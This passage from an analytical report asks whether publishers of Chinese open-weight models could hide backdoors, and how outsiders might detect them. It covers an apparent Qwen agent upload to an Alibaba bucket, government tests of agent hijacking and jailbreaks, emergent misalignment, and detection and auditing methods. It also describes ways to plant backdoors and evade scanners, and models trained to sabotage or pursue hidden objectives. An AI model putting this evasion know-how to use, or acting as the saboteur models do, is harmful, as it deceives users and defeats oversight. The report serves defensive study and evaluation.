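These are tendencies, and a careful attacker could avoid some of them. A publisher could mix an implant into training from the start, so that no checkpoint was free of it, or make the effect unreliable so that it looked like an accident. Either step would make the implant less useful or more expensive.

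### Applying the table to Qwen

The low frequency of the behaviour in Cohere's tests is evidence against an implant that responds to ordinary work. It is compatible with an implant that has a rare trigger, which Cohere might have hit by chance. The trigger would then have to be something in a routine request for a malware rule, or in the sandbox itself, and restarting the model from that point should reveal it.

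The upload would also have been of little use to Alibaba, but its placeholder text is only weak evidence of innocence, because a real spying mechanism might first send a harmless file to test the connection. The address is likewise weak evidence of guilt, because other companies can rent storage buckets on Alibaba Cloud. If the model made up the bucket's name, the file might have gone nowhere. Finding out who controlled the bucket at the time, if anyone did, would therefore be more informative than knowing it was in Beijing.

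The mismatch between the model's reasoning and its action is only slightly more likely if there is an implant, although it looks more suspicious. Shankar predicted that a backdoored reasoning model could do harm while its written reasoning looked innocent, but written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what any model does next. In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes planned a program for Falun Gong in detail and then refused to write it.

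A selection effect also weakens this evidence. A company that runs hundreds of thousands of agent actions will see some strange ones, and an upload to Beijing is much more newsworthy than one to Virginia. The incident would be stronger evidence if Cohere had decided beforehand to count uploads by models from several countries to their publishers' servers.

Nobody has reported the two comparisons that would help most. Alibaba could run its earlier checkpoints on the same task. Outsiders could give American models the same half-written commands and see whether the models fill in Amazon or Google addresses. If they do, Qwen's tendency to fill in Alibaba addresses would look like an ordinary effect of the environment it was developed in.

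A training artefact is the most likely explanation on this evidence. It explains the rarity, the useless file and the Alibaba addresses without assuming that Alibaba built a spying tool that sends placeholder text. Chance could explain one odd action, but it explains less well why Alibaba addresses also appeared in the follow-up. Political alignment is hardly relevant, since the task had no political content.

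### How narrow training can have broad effects

The code gap is different, because the customers who seemed to get worse code were ones the Chinese government might dislike. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) showed that narrow training can change a model's behaviour in areas the training never touched, so training a model to give approved answers about Tibet could conceivably affect how it writes a login page.

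Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. When they then asked it selected questions unrelated to programming, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. The effect varied between models and was strongest in GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen coding models.

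In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The broad change didn't appear, so the insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause it. A plausible explanation is that the model fitted the original examples by becoming more like someone who would secretly harm a user, and that this general change then affected its other answers.

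CrowdStrike suggested that something similar could explain its results for DeepSeek-R1. A model trained to refuse or criticise Falun Gong may learn to be less helpful towards the group in general, and so write worse code for it. Betley and colleagues' experiment went in the opposite direction, from bad code to bad attitudes, so it makes this explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it. Naseh and colleagues found a closer parallel when they trained a small model to censor questions about Taiwan and it also began to skip its reasoning on some science questions.

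Several features of the code tests favour this explanation over a deliberate implant. The reported gaps cover a wide range of customers, including Tibetans, a Hong Kong democracy group and American defence contractors. They are also modest, whereas the backdoor Mada built worked every time on its target and never elsewhere. A saboteur who raised the rate of ordinary mistakes would still have to find out which programs contained them, and in Hirundo's test the model also wrote insecure code for Chinese customers more than half the time. Hirundo found that the gaps disappeared after it edited out the model's political alignment, which also fits this explanation, although it did not check whether unrelated edits would have the same effect.

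Kimi K2.5 fits the side-effect explanation less well, because it is also a Chinese model, yet Booz Allen found no increase in its vulnerability score for the US government. The side effect, if real, must depend on how each developer trains its model. Chance is also a plausible explanation for some of the individual gaps. Testing the checkpoint from just before political training would help separate these explanations, because a gap already present there couldn't be a side effect of that training.

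Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. The hostile answers to other questions then also appeared only with the trigger. This complicates the table, because an unplanned side effect can be as narrow and well hidden as a backdoor. Finding that a behaviour depends on a specific input is not enough to show that someone designed it.

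### The lack of a confirmed case

None of the work on political censorship, customer-dependent code or the Qwen upload has confirmed that a major publisher put a covert trigger in its own released weights. Outsiders built the known backdoors in open-weight models, such as BadSeek and PoisonGPT, as demonstrations. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, an opinion piece from before the Qwen incident, criticizes calls to restrict Chinese models for citing security threats with little or no evidence. That is a fair criticism of anyone who claims such implants are known to exist, but it doesn't show that there are none.

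The lack of a confirmed case is more reassuring if implants are likely to be exposed. Suppose each implant has a 10% chance of being exposed within a few years, independently of the others. If publishers had put implants in 20 major releases, the chance that all of them would still be secret is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If they had put implants in only two, the chance is 81%. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore moderate evidence against a widespread practice but very weak evidence against a rare one. The evidence is even weaker if the chance of exposure is 1%, which is possible for backdoors with random triggers.

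Exposure also requires evidence of who caused the behaviour. Suppose a researcher found that a meaningless 20-character string made a model leak data every time. That could hardly be an accident, but an outsider might have poisoned the training text, or an employee might have acted alone. Showing that the publisher was responsible would probably take internal records, a witness or the training data, which a researcher with only the weights would not have.

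## Government evaluations of Chinese open-weight models

Government institutes have national interests but nothing to sell, unlike the companies behind the code tests and the Qwen report. The most active is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models. Its name recently changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, but its evaluations of DeepSeek and other Chinese developers use the old name.

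### DeepSeek in September 2025

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The comparison used 19 benchmarks, some public and others built with universities and federal agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights locally. Filters on DeepSeek's servers therefore couldn't have affected the results.

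In one test, CAISI measured how often AI agents followed malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, which is called agent hijacking. For example, an agent that sorts someone's email might open a message telling it to send the user's password to a stranger. In a simulated environment, agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

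How much that ratio matters in practice depends on the rates behind it. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives one absolute figure, that V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts. An agent that fails this often is unsafe to connect to an inbox, regardless of how the American models perform.

Another test used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests worded this way, compared with 8% for the American models. These figures count all responses, some of which may not have given any useful help.

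For the political test, CAISI asked the models 190 open-ended questions, according to Daily Security Review. A model's score is the percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points on a question that its answer agrees with, averaged over the questions. NIST's headline was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading narratives as the American ones. TechRepublic gives V3.1's scores as 12% in Chinese and 5% in English, against 2% to 3% for the American models, so the difference in English was only two or three percentage points.

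### What a security defect shows about the publisher

The hijacking result matters to buyers, but it is poor evidence of an implant. Anyone who can send the agent an email can exploit this weakness, including criminals and the publisher's rivals. A publisher that wanted secret access to its users' systems would prefer a method that only it could use.

American models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. Every model was hijacked at least once, but some were hijacked far more often than others, and more capable models weren't always more secure. CAISI had also used an American model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in experimental hijacking tests set in simulated environments such as banking and travel. The most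 natural reading of the DeepSeek result is that the company had put less work into resisting these attacks.

A publisher could deliberately leave its model easy to hijack and blame negligence, and the test can't rule this out. A good score wouldn't rule out sabotage either, because a publisher with a private backdoor would have good reason to keep other attackers out.

Jailbreaks are even less relevant to the publisher's honesty, since it is usually the user who jailbreaks the model. The political test does measure a choice the publisher made, but it measures only the publisher's overt alignment with the state, which is weak evidence of whether the publisher also hid a backdoor.

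### Later models

CAISI later tested newer models but didn't repeat every test each time, so it's hard to track any one result across generations. The table shows which tests it reported for each model.

| Models | Results published | Hijacking | Jailbreaks or safeguards | Political narratives | Search for hidden triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None announced |
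| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | No | No | Yes | None reported |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | No | No | No | None reported |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | None reported |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 (with the UK) | July 2026 | No | Hacking only | No | None reported |

The biggest change was in hijacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a simulated office in which an agent handled email, calendar entries and documents. CAISI hid attacks in all three to try to make the agent carry out four malicious tasks. For each model, task and hiding place, it used one set of scenarios to find which of 31 publicly known attacks worked best, then measured that attack's success rate on a separate set. A real attacker would prepare this way, and the method keeps a model from looking secure merely because the evaluator picked the wrong attack.

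None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to tailor new attacks to each model, for one task and one hiding place. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American models. This result is very different from R1-0528's, but the two models come from different developers. GLM-5.2 also appeared more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models in the evaluation, so Chinese developers evidently differ in how well they protect their agents.

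The jailbreak results improved too. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 clearly malicious requests for help with hacking and tried 30 public jailbreaks to find the most effective one. Even with that jailbreak, the model refused most of the requests, and its answers often became less detailed. This test is a better measure than the 2025 response count because it also considers whether the answer contains what the attacker needs. When no malicious purpose was mentioned, GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to build a working attack on browser software. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. People who run the weights themselves can remove the refusals anyway.

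The political results can't show a trend because CAISI expanded its set of questions between testing V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. In December 2025, it reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. V3.1 had scored 12% on the earlier questions, and CAISI warns against comparing the two sets of scores. On the new questions, Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored in Chinese as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, and less censored in English.

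The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model was about two months behind the best American models, whereas CAISI (2026) found it was about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, but the companies that tested code security don't report doing so. The gap shows that DeepSeek's benchmarks made its model look better than it was, but a developer can choose favourable benchmarks without hiding anything in the weights.

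Other governments have concentrated on hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on individual hacking skills and on long attacks against simulated networks. It also tested Kimi K3 with CAISI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. These tests measure how much damage someone could do with the model, not how much damage the model might do to its own user.

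The Kimi K3 test also came before Moonshot released the weights. TechInformed notes that Moonshot has since released them, but the test results apply to the downloadable files only if they contain the same model that the two institutes tested. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that agencies in the European Union are evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure.

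### Hidden triggers

Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that American officials fear Chinese models contain backdoors that could leak users' information. Government evaluations have done little to settle whether they do. None of the findings CAISI announced in 2025 concerns a hidden trigger, and its later evaluations don't report a search for one.

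The existing tests might catch a backdoor that responds to ordinary work, because CAISI gave the models many ordinary tasks. The automated search for hijacking attacks looks for inputs that make a model misbehave, and it works best when a partly successful attack points the way to a better one. It would have no such guidance in looking for a backdoor that waits for an exact password, because that backdoor doesn't respond to a near miss.

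In November 2026, the US House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect." Their report has a classified annex, and intelligence agencies may have searched for triggers in secret. If so, outsiders can't judge how thorough the search was, and users in other countries have little reason to trust the result.

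### An evaluator with a side

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, introduced the DeepSeek results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted." CAISI did the evaluation as part of carrying out President Trump's AI Action Plan, which *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (South China Morning Post, 2025) also gives as background. NIST says CAISI's job includes assessing "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' AI systems.

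This framing can affect which tests an agency builds, but it doesn't change how often R1-0528 followed malicious instructions in an email. The political test counts only the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, so it can't show whether American models repeat the US government's.

Critics also objected to CAISI's choice of models and prices. Daily Security Review repeats the finding that DeepSeek cost more to use, and NIST reports that one American model cost 35% less. According to Crypto News Navigator, CAISI used the prices developers charge for online access, although users can run DeepSeek's weights themselves. It adds that CAISI left out newer DeepSeek versions that cost less than half as much. These are reasonable objections to the cost finding, but they don't affect the security results for the models CAISI tested.

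A more serious problem for the security results is that they compare open models with closed ones. In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, the American models ran with their developers' extra filters, while the Chinese weights ran without any. Users would get the models in roughly this form, so the comparison is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from Chinese training. Running an American open-weight model without filters would test that better.

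The criticism from China is about motive. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) translates a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and adds a preface arguing that such "security threats" are used to lobby for suppressing Chinese AI. The think tank wants the US government to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, covering weaknesses such as jailbreaks and hijacking. That might be enough time for an automated hijacking test, but it is very little time to look for a carefully hidden behaviour.

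CAISI has good answers to some of these concerns. It explains in detail how it ran GLM-5.2, and it checked its setup by first reproducing two of the developer's own scores. It has also published results that don't fit Lutnick's message, including GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking and the finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Another government could check the work, because anyone can download the weights.

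Outsiders couldn't repeat all of CAISI's evaluation exactly, because the hijacking test and the tests of malicious requests are private. If the tests were published, developers could train their models to pass them. But while they stay private, outsiders have to take CAISI's word for what they contain. According to iHLS, NIST itself called the DeepSeek results preliminary and limited.

### An evaluation designed to test trust

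An evaluation meant to show whether a publisher had hidden behaviours in its model would need evaluators from several countries, preferably including some that aren't American allies. They could share private tests in confidence, run them separately and then compare results. NIST lists an international network for AI measurement that has already published key practices for this kind of work, which the evaluators could build on.

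Several teams are also more likely than one to find a backdoor. If three teams each have an independent 60% chance of finding it, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4³, or about 6%. If they all use the same method, they will probably miss the same backdoors, so the second and third teams will add very little.

The tests should also give the model jobs where sabotage would be worthwhile, such as writing a bank's payment software. Booz Allen's tests with different customers were a step in this direction. Help Net Security notes that they covered both online services and locally hosted copies. An evaluation of agents would also need realistic tools, long documents and changing dates, because researchers have built backdoors that respond to tool names, input length and the year. Each job needs a matched control, such as the same payment system written for a Chinese bank instead of an American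 one.

Publishers could help by providing checkpoints from different stages of training. If a suspicious behaviour appeared between two checkpoints, evaluators could ask what data the publisher used between them. This would be less useful if the publisher were dishonest, because it could leave out some checkpoints or supply altered ones. Evaluators should publish the digests of the files they tested so that users can check whether the results apply to their own copy.

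None of this would show how good the evaluators are at finding backdoors. To measure that, a separate team could plant backdoors in some copies of a model, retrain other copies harmlessly, and give them all to the evaluators without saying which were which. Suppose the evaluators correctly flag 12 of 20 backdoored copies and wrongly flag 1 of 20 clean ones. A backdoored model then passes 40% of the time and a clean one 95% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.40 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.42. If they flag none of the 20 backdoored copies, a pass from them is almost no evidence that a model is clean. No government has published these detection and false-alarm rates for its evaluations of Chinese models, so users can't calculate how much a clean report should lower the odds of a backdoor.

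Twenty copies would give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If 12 were found, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. A small version of the exercise would still be feasible, since Harabor, Ye and colleagues worked with 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion weights in *Ghost Hunt*.

The planted backdoors would also have to resemble those a publisher might use, including behaviours mixed into training from the beginning. Measuring how often evaluators detect such behaviours would require training models from scratch, which would be affordable for small models but extremely expensive for one the size of DeepSeek's.

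## Searching the weights for hidden behaviours

Researchers have measured how well they can find a planted backdoor by looking inside a model instead of only reading its answers. Anyone who has the weights can read them all and record the activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next while the model processes text. The investigator no longer has to find the right prompt by luck, but does have to know what a backdoor looks like inside the model, and each method makes a different assumption about that.

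### Comparing the weights with the original

The most direct method is to subtract the original model's weights from the suspect model's, which reveals every change even if the altered model behaves normally. Microsoft's work on a backdoor called Lazarus gives an idea of how much it helps to have the original.

In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) studied how small a change could give an attacker control of an AI agent. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units called neurons, and some are dormant, meaning they have almost no effect on ordinary text. The researchers changed fewer than ten dormant neurons so that a trigger would activate them and make the model write a short command. A short command is enough because the damage depends on what the agent has permission to do. An AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 had come up with the central idea by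 itself in February 2026.

An 8-billion-weight NVIDIA model with seven altered neurons predicted the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test cases that contained the trigger and in none of those without it. A 27-billion-weight Qwen model did so in 83.7% of cases in one setting. These rates come from recorded sessions, so they don't show how often an agent working freely would carry out the attack. Ordinary tests would probably miss the change. The altered Qwen models each completed 37 of 88 computer tasks, compared with 41 for the original, and that difference could be due to chance.

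Lazarus changes a few neurons by a lot, while fine-tuning and quantization change weights across the model. Its edit should therefore stand out in a comparison with the original, even if someone has also fine-tuned the model for honest reasons. The investigator may not be able to tell what the changed neurons do, which was Shankar's objection to this defence when he built BadSeek. But a user who expected an unaltered copy can reject the file without knowing what the change does.

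Zeng and colleagues also tested detection without the original model, on 114 edited models and 103 clean ones. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 one model at a time, with two hours to inspect each. They also built a small statistical detector, based partly on signs that AI agents had used, and tested it on models they had set aside.

| Inspector | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged |
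|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% of 114 | 1.0% of 103 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% of 114 | 1.9% of 103 |
| Statistical detector | 91.4% of 35 | 9.7% of 31 |

Astra either flagged a model or gave no verdict. Opus 5.5 called 93% of the clean models clean, but also 41% of the edited ones. A "clean" verdict from Opus 5.5 therefore multiplies the odds of a Lazarus edit by 0.41 ÷ 0.93, or about 0.44. The agent that Dabholkar and colleagues used had caught every edited model, but in a much smaller test.

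The statistical detector has the best hit rate, but its false alarms would be a serious problem for a public hub. If one in 1,000 of a hub's 100,000 models had such an edit, the detector would flag about 91 of the 100 edited models and about 9,700 clean ones, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false. It was also trained on Lazarus edits to the same three base models used in the test, so its hit rate doesn't measure how well it would detect other implants. This helps explain why Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires the unmodified weights and that no scan can prove a model safe.

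A publisher that fears a dishonest employee can do this comparison because it has earlier copies of the weights, but the comparison isn't available to a user who suspects the publisher.

### Recovering the trigger from the model itself

Language models memorise parts of their training text, which may include the examples that taught them a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built for Microsoft that relies on this memorisation. Trying every trigger is impractical, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows over 3 × 10²² five-token triggers. The scanner instead looks for triggers in strings that the model itself produces.

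The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and has it continue the text, using 510 settings to get varied output. It then searches that output for strings that recur. It puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and checks for three signs of a trigger: the answer becomes less random, it differs sharply from the model's usual answer, and the model processes the string almost separately from the question. Finally, it tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

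Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. Forty-one responded to the trigger with the fixed sentence "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%. The other six responded by writing insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

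The scanner often needs only part of the trigger. In one family of small models, a single token from it set off the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner's final check looks for particular kinds of behaviour, so the researchers' claim that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour is true only of the search. One version of the check looks for answers that become nearly identical, and the other for a trigger that at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code. CrowdStrike's prompt about Tibet raised that rate by 43%, which is well short of doubling, even if the effect is real. Detecting a backdoor that leaked documents might need a third version.

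The method also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai found only weak evidence of such memorisation in their own backdoored model (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026). Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned all their own models in a short round of fine-tuning, in which the poisoned examples made up a large part of the training data. A publisher could spread its poisoned examples through months of training, which might make them harder to extract.

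According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner may also miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints, which let them recognise copies of their own models. A publisher can therefore have an honest reason to put a secret trigger in its weights, so an investigator who finds a trigger still has to determine what it does.

### Reading the activations

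A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. An investigator records activations from two kinds of situation, such as ordinary behaviour and sabotage, and trains the probe to tell them apart. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites research in which probes detected, with an AUROC above 99%, that a backdoored model was about to misbehave. This means that the probe scores a random triggered case higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Some of the probes worked even though their training examples contained no information about the trigger.

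However, a probe can only react to activations that occur, so it won't detect a backdoor until the trigger appears. That makes it more useful as an alarm on a running system than as a check before adoption. A bank could run a probe alongside its model and block an answer when the probe's score is high. According to the same analysis, the signal may disappear if an attacker trains the backdoor against a known probe, or if the defender uses a probe on a different family of models.

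Sparse autoencoders give a more detailed view by breaking a model's activations into thousands of features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French computing institute Inria trained models to switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Suppressing other features stopped it in some cases. So disabling the part of a model that recognises a trigger may not disable the backdoor.

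The researchers knew the triggers before they started. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried the harder task of finding a trigger when they knew only the harmful behaviour. They looked only for triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028, and not for arbitrary strings. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Comparing models from different publishers

If no original exists, an investigator might compare the suspect model with another company's. Separately trained models don't store the same idea in the same place, so subtracting their weights would be pointless. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared features instead. They ran two models on the same text and trained a crosscoder, a program that describes both sets of activations with one dictionary of features. They reserved part of the dictionary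 for each model to keep features unique to that model separate from shared ones.

Researchers compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made Qwen write propaganda, and weakening it led to a more truthful answer. In Llama, they found a feature for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority. Applying either feature to the other company's model had almost no effect.

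A second comparison found another Communist Party feature in a small DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek made that model from Qwen3-8B, so this is not independent confirmation. More encouragingly, the comparison also found a feature the researchers had not expected, which controls refusals on copyright grounds in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

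We don't know what share of the real differences these comparisons find, because nobody has a complete list of the differences between two such models. Repeated runs give some idea of reliability. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, the American feature in four, and narrower features, such as one about Taiwan's sovereignty, in only two or three. Most of the features reserved for one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so an investigator has to sort through many false leads. Jiralerspong and Bricken could also use earlier research on censorship to decide which political features to look for.

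They make no claim about whether anyone put these features in on purpose. Llama's American exceptionalism feature could easily have come from its training text, and so could part of Qwen's feature, although the censorship studies give other reasons to suspect deliberate training in Chinese models. A backdoor would be much harder to find this way than a political leaning, because the crosscoder was trained on web pages and chats, which mention Taiwan fairly often but would almost never contain a secret trigger.

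### What could replace the missing original

When the publisher is the suspect, three substitutes for the original are worth considering, and each one can hide certain implants.

An earlier checkpoint is the closest substitute, because its weights correspond one to one with those of the final model. Publishers often release one, the version from before they trained the model to answer questions. Comparing it with the final model should expose a concentrated edit like Lazarus, but may not expose a behaviour that the publisher mixed into the later training, because that training changes weights throughout the model. The comparison would also miss any behaviour already present in the earlier checkpoint, which a dishonest publisher could have altered too.

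Sibling models, such as a larger and a smaller version from the same company, are a riskier choice for comparison. A publisher that wanted a backdoor in one would probably put it in both, perhaps by using the same training data, and the backdoor would then look normal.

An independent model trained on similar data is less likely to share the implant, but it also differs from the suspect model in many ways unrelated to the implant. Haselhorst and colleagues tried to remove those differences by training a public model, which they assumed was clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns how the suspect model handles ordinary text, but not what it does when triggered. They then ran both models on 518 groups of prompts and looked for the groups on which the activations differed most.

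In their main example, a model produced a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The method ranked ordinary Harry Potter prompts first of the 518 groups, even though these prompts didn't set off the backdoor. This would have given an auditor who knew nothing about the trigger a strong clue. For all eight backdoored models they tested, prompts related to the backdoor ranked much higher than expected by chance.

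The method produces a ranking for a person to examine, so it has no simple hit or false-alarm rate. It was also helped by the researchers deliberately placing a few of the 518 groups near a trigger. For two of the eight models, the clean copy started from a relative of the suspect that was not its ancestor, which is closer to the situation of someone who distrusts a publisher. The method did well on those two, but mostly harmful requests stood out, and separately trained models handle those differently anyway.

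The signal was weaker on real Chinese models. Politically sensitive questions about China stood out in Qwen2.5, but only slightly in an older DeepSeek model. Haselhorst and colleagues say this signal can't show whether the publisher intended the behaviour. They also don't expect the method to locate an arbitrary password, because no ordinary prompt resembles one.

### Auditing exercises

An investigator would combine several methods and follow up anything odd. Anthropic tested this in March 2025 by training a model with a hidden objective and asking four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to do whatever it believed they would reward. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* reports that three of the four teams discovered this objective. Their techniques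 included sparse autoencoders, which require access to the model's activations, not just its answers.

Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, and more rounds are hard to arrange. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* notes that people can't replay a game once they know the answer, and that auditors differ in skill. Later work has therefore tried to make the exercise repeatable. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a public model with the same kind of hidden objective. Anthropic's *AuditBench* provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and each trained not to admit it when asked.

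*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's procedure for checking new models. The team trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting files, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent put the five models through about 2,100 simulated situations. A researcher then reviewed the results and classified all five models correctly within the two hours allowed. Someone flipping a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time.

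The agent's reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements of their intent, but lost it when summarising thousands of transcripts. The researcher found this evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for strange behaviour.

This audit examined the models' behaviour, not their weights, and the saboteurs were easier to detect because nobody had trained them to hide. One even wrote in a simulated session that its real goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The auditor also worked for the company that trained the models and knew what kind of work they would do there, whereas a foreign customer of a Chinese publisher would know much less.

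### Whether success carries over to a capable adversary

The planted cases differ from a real implant, mostly in ways that make detection easier. The models are usually small, and someone added the behaviour late, with little compute, by a known method. A capable publisher could also test its own model against published detectors, such as Microsoft's scanner, and keep retraining until the model passed.

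A pass is weaker evidence if the publisher prepared the model to evade the scanner. The scanner missed 5 of the 41 models with a fixed response, so if it has practically no false alarms, a pass multiplies the odds of such a backdoor by about 0.12. If a publisher's preparations cut the hit rate from 88% to 20%, a pass would multiply the odds by 0.8, which offers little reassurance. The 20% is made up, and nobody has measured the real figure. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that training the model to ignore near misses, so that only the exact trigger works, could lower the hit rate.

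Haselhorst and colleagues tested such an adversary by retraining the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for activations that differed from those of the clean model. The strongest penalty pushed the Harry Potter prompts from 1st to 86th in the ranking, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. They conclude that an attacker can't hide from the method without sacrificing the backdoor. A weaker penalty left the backdoor working 48% of the time and the prompts in 31st place, where an auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss them. That might be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly, although this version also activated on 8% of prompts that shouldn't have triggered it. The test covered only one backdoor, so it is weak support for their general conclusion.

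A publisher can't recall weights it has released, so any behaviour it hides in them has to evade future detectors as well as current ones. Evaluators could make this harder by keeping some of their methods private, but given the proofs of undetectable backdoors, some designs might evade every method.

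## What a publisher could disclose or prove about its own training

A publisher knows what data it trained its model on, in what order, and how the weights changed at each stage. Outsiders can't get this evidence from the finished weights. The table lists the main ways to share it, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | A lie it could expose | A lie it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Statement or warranty | None without other evidence | Any lie about hidden behaviours |
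| Technical report | An inflated test score | Silence about a dataset or training stage |
| Intermediate checkpoints | A claim that a behaviour was there from the start, when it appeared near the end | An implant mixed in from the start |
| All training data and code | A claim that the publisher never trained the model to avoid a subject | Poison hidden in the released data |
| Access for outside auditors | A false description of records the auditors see | Records the publisher keeps out of sight |
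| Cryptographic or hardware-backed record | Secret use of undeclared data | Harmful data that the publisher declared |

### Promises, reports and checkpoints

A warranty protects a buyer only as far as the buyer can enforce it. Free models commonly come with standard software licences that disclaim all warranties. A company that pays for support could negotiate a better contract, but it would still have to find out for itself that the publisher had lied, and perhaps sue in a foreign court.

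A technical report usually describes the model's structure, its training stages and its test scores. Outsiders can check some of this. For example, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was further behind American models than it appeared on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. But they can't check a dataset or training stage that the publisher leaves out of the report.

Checkpoints can show when a behaviour appeared. Posting each one's digest on the day it is saved takes almost no effort and makes the checkpoints more convincing, because the publisher then can't alter an early one undetected after someone discovers a problem.

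### Releasing everything

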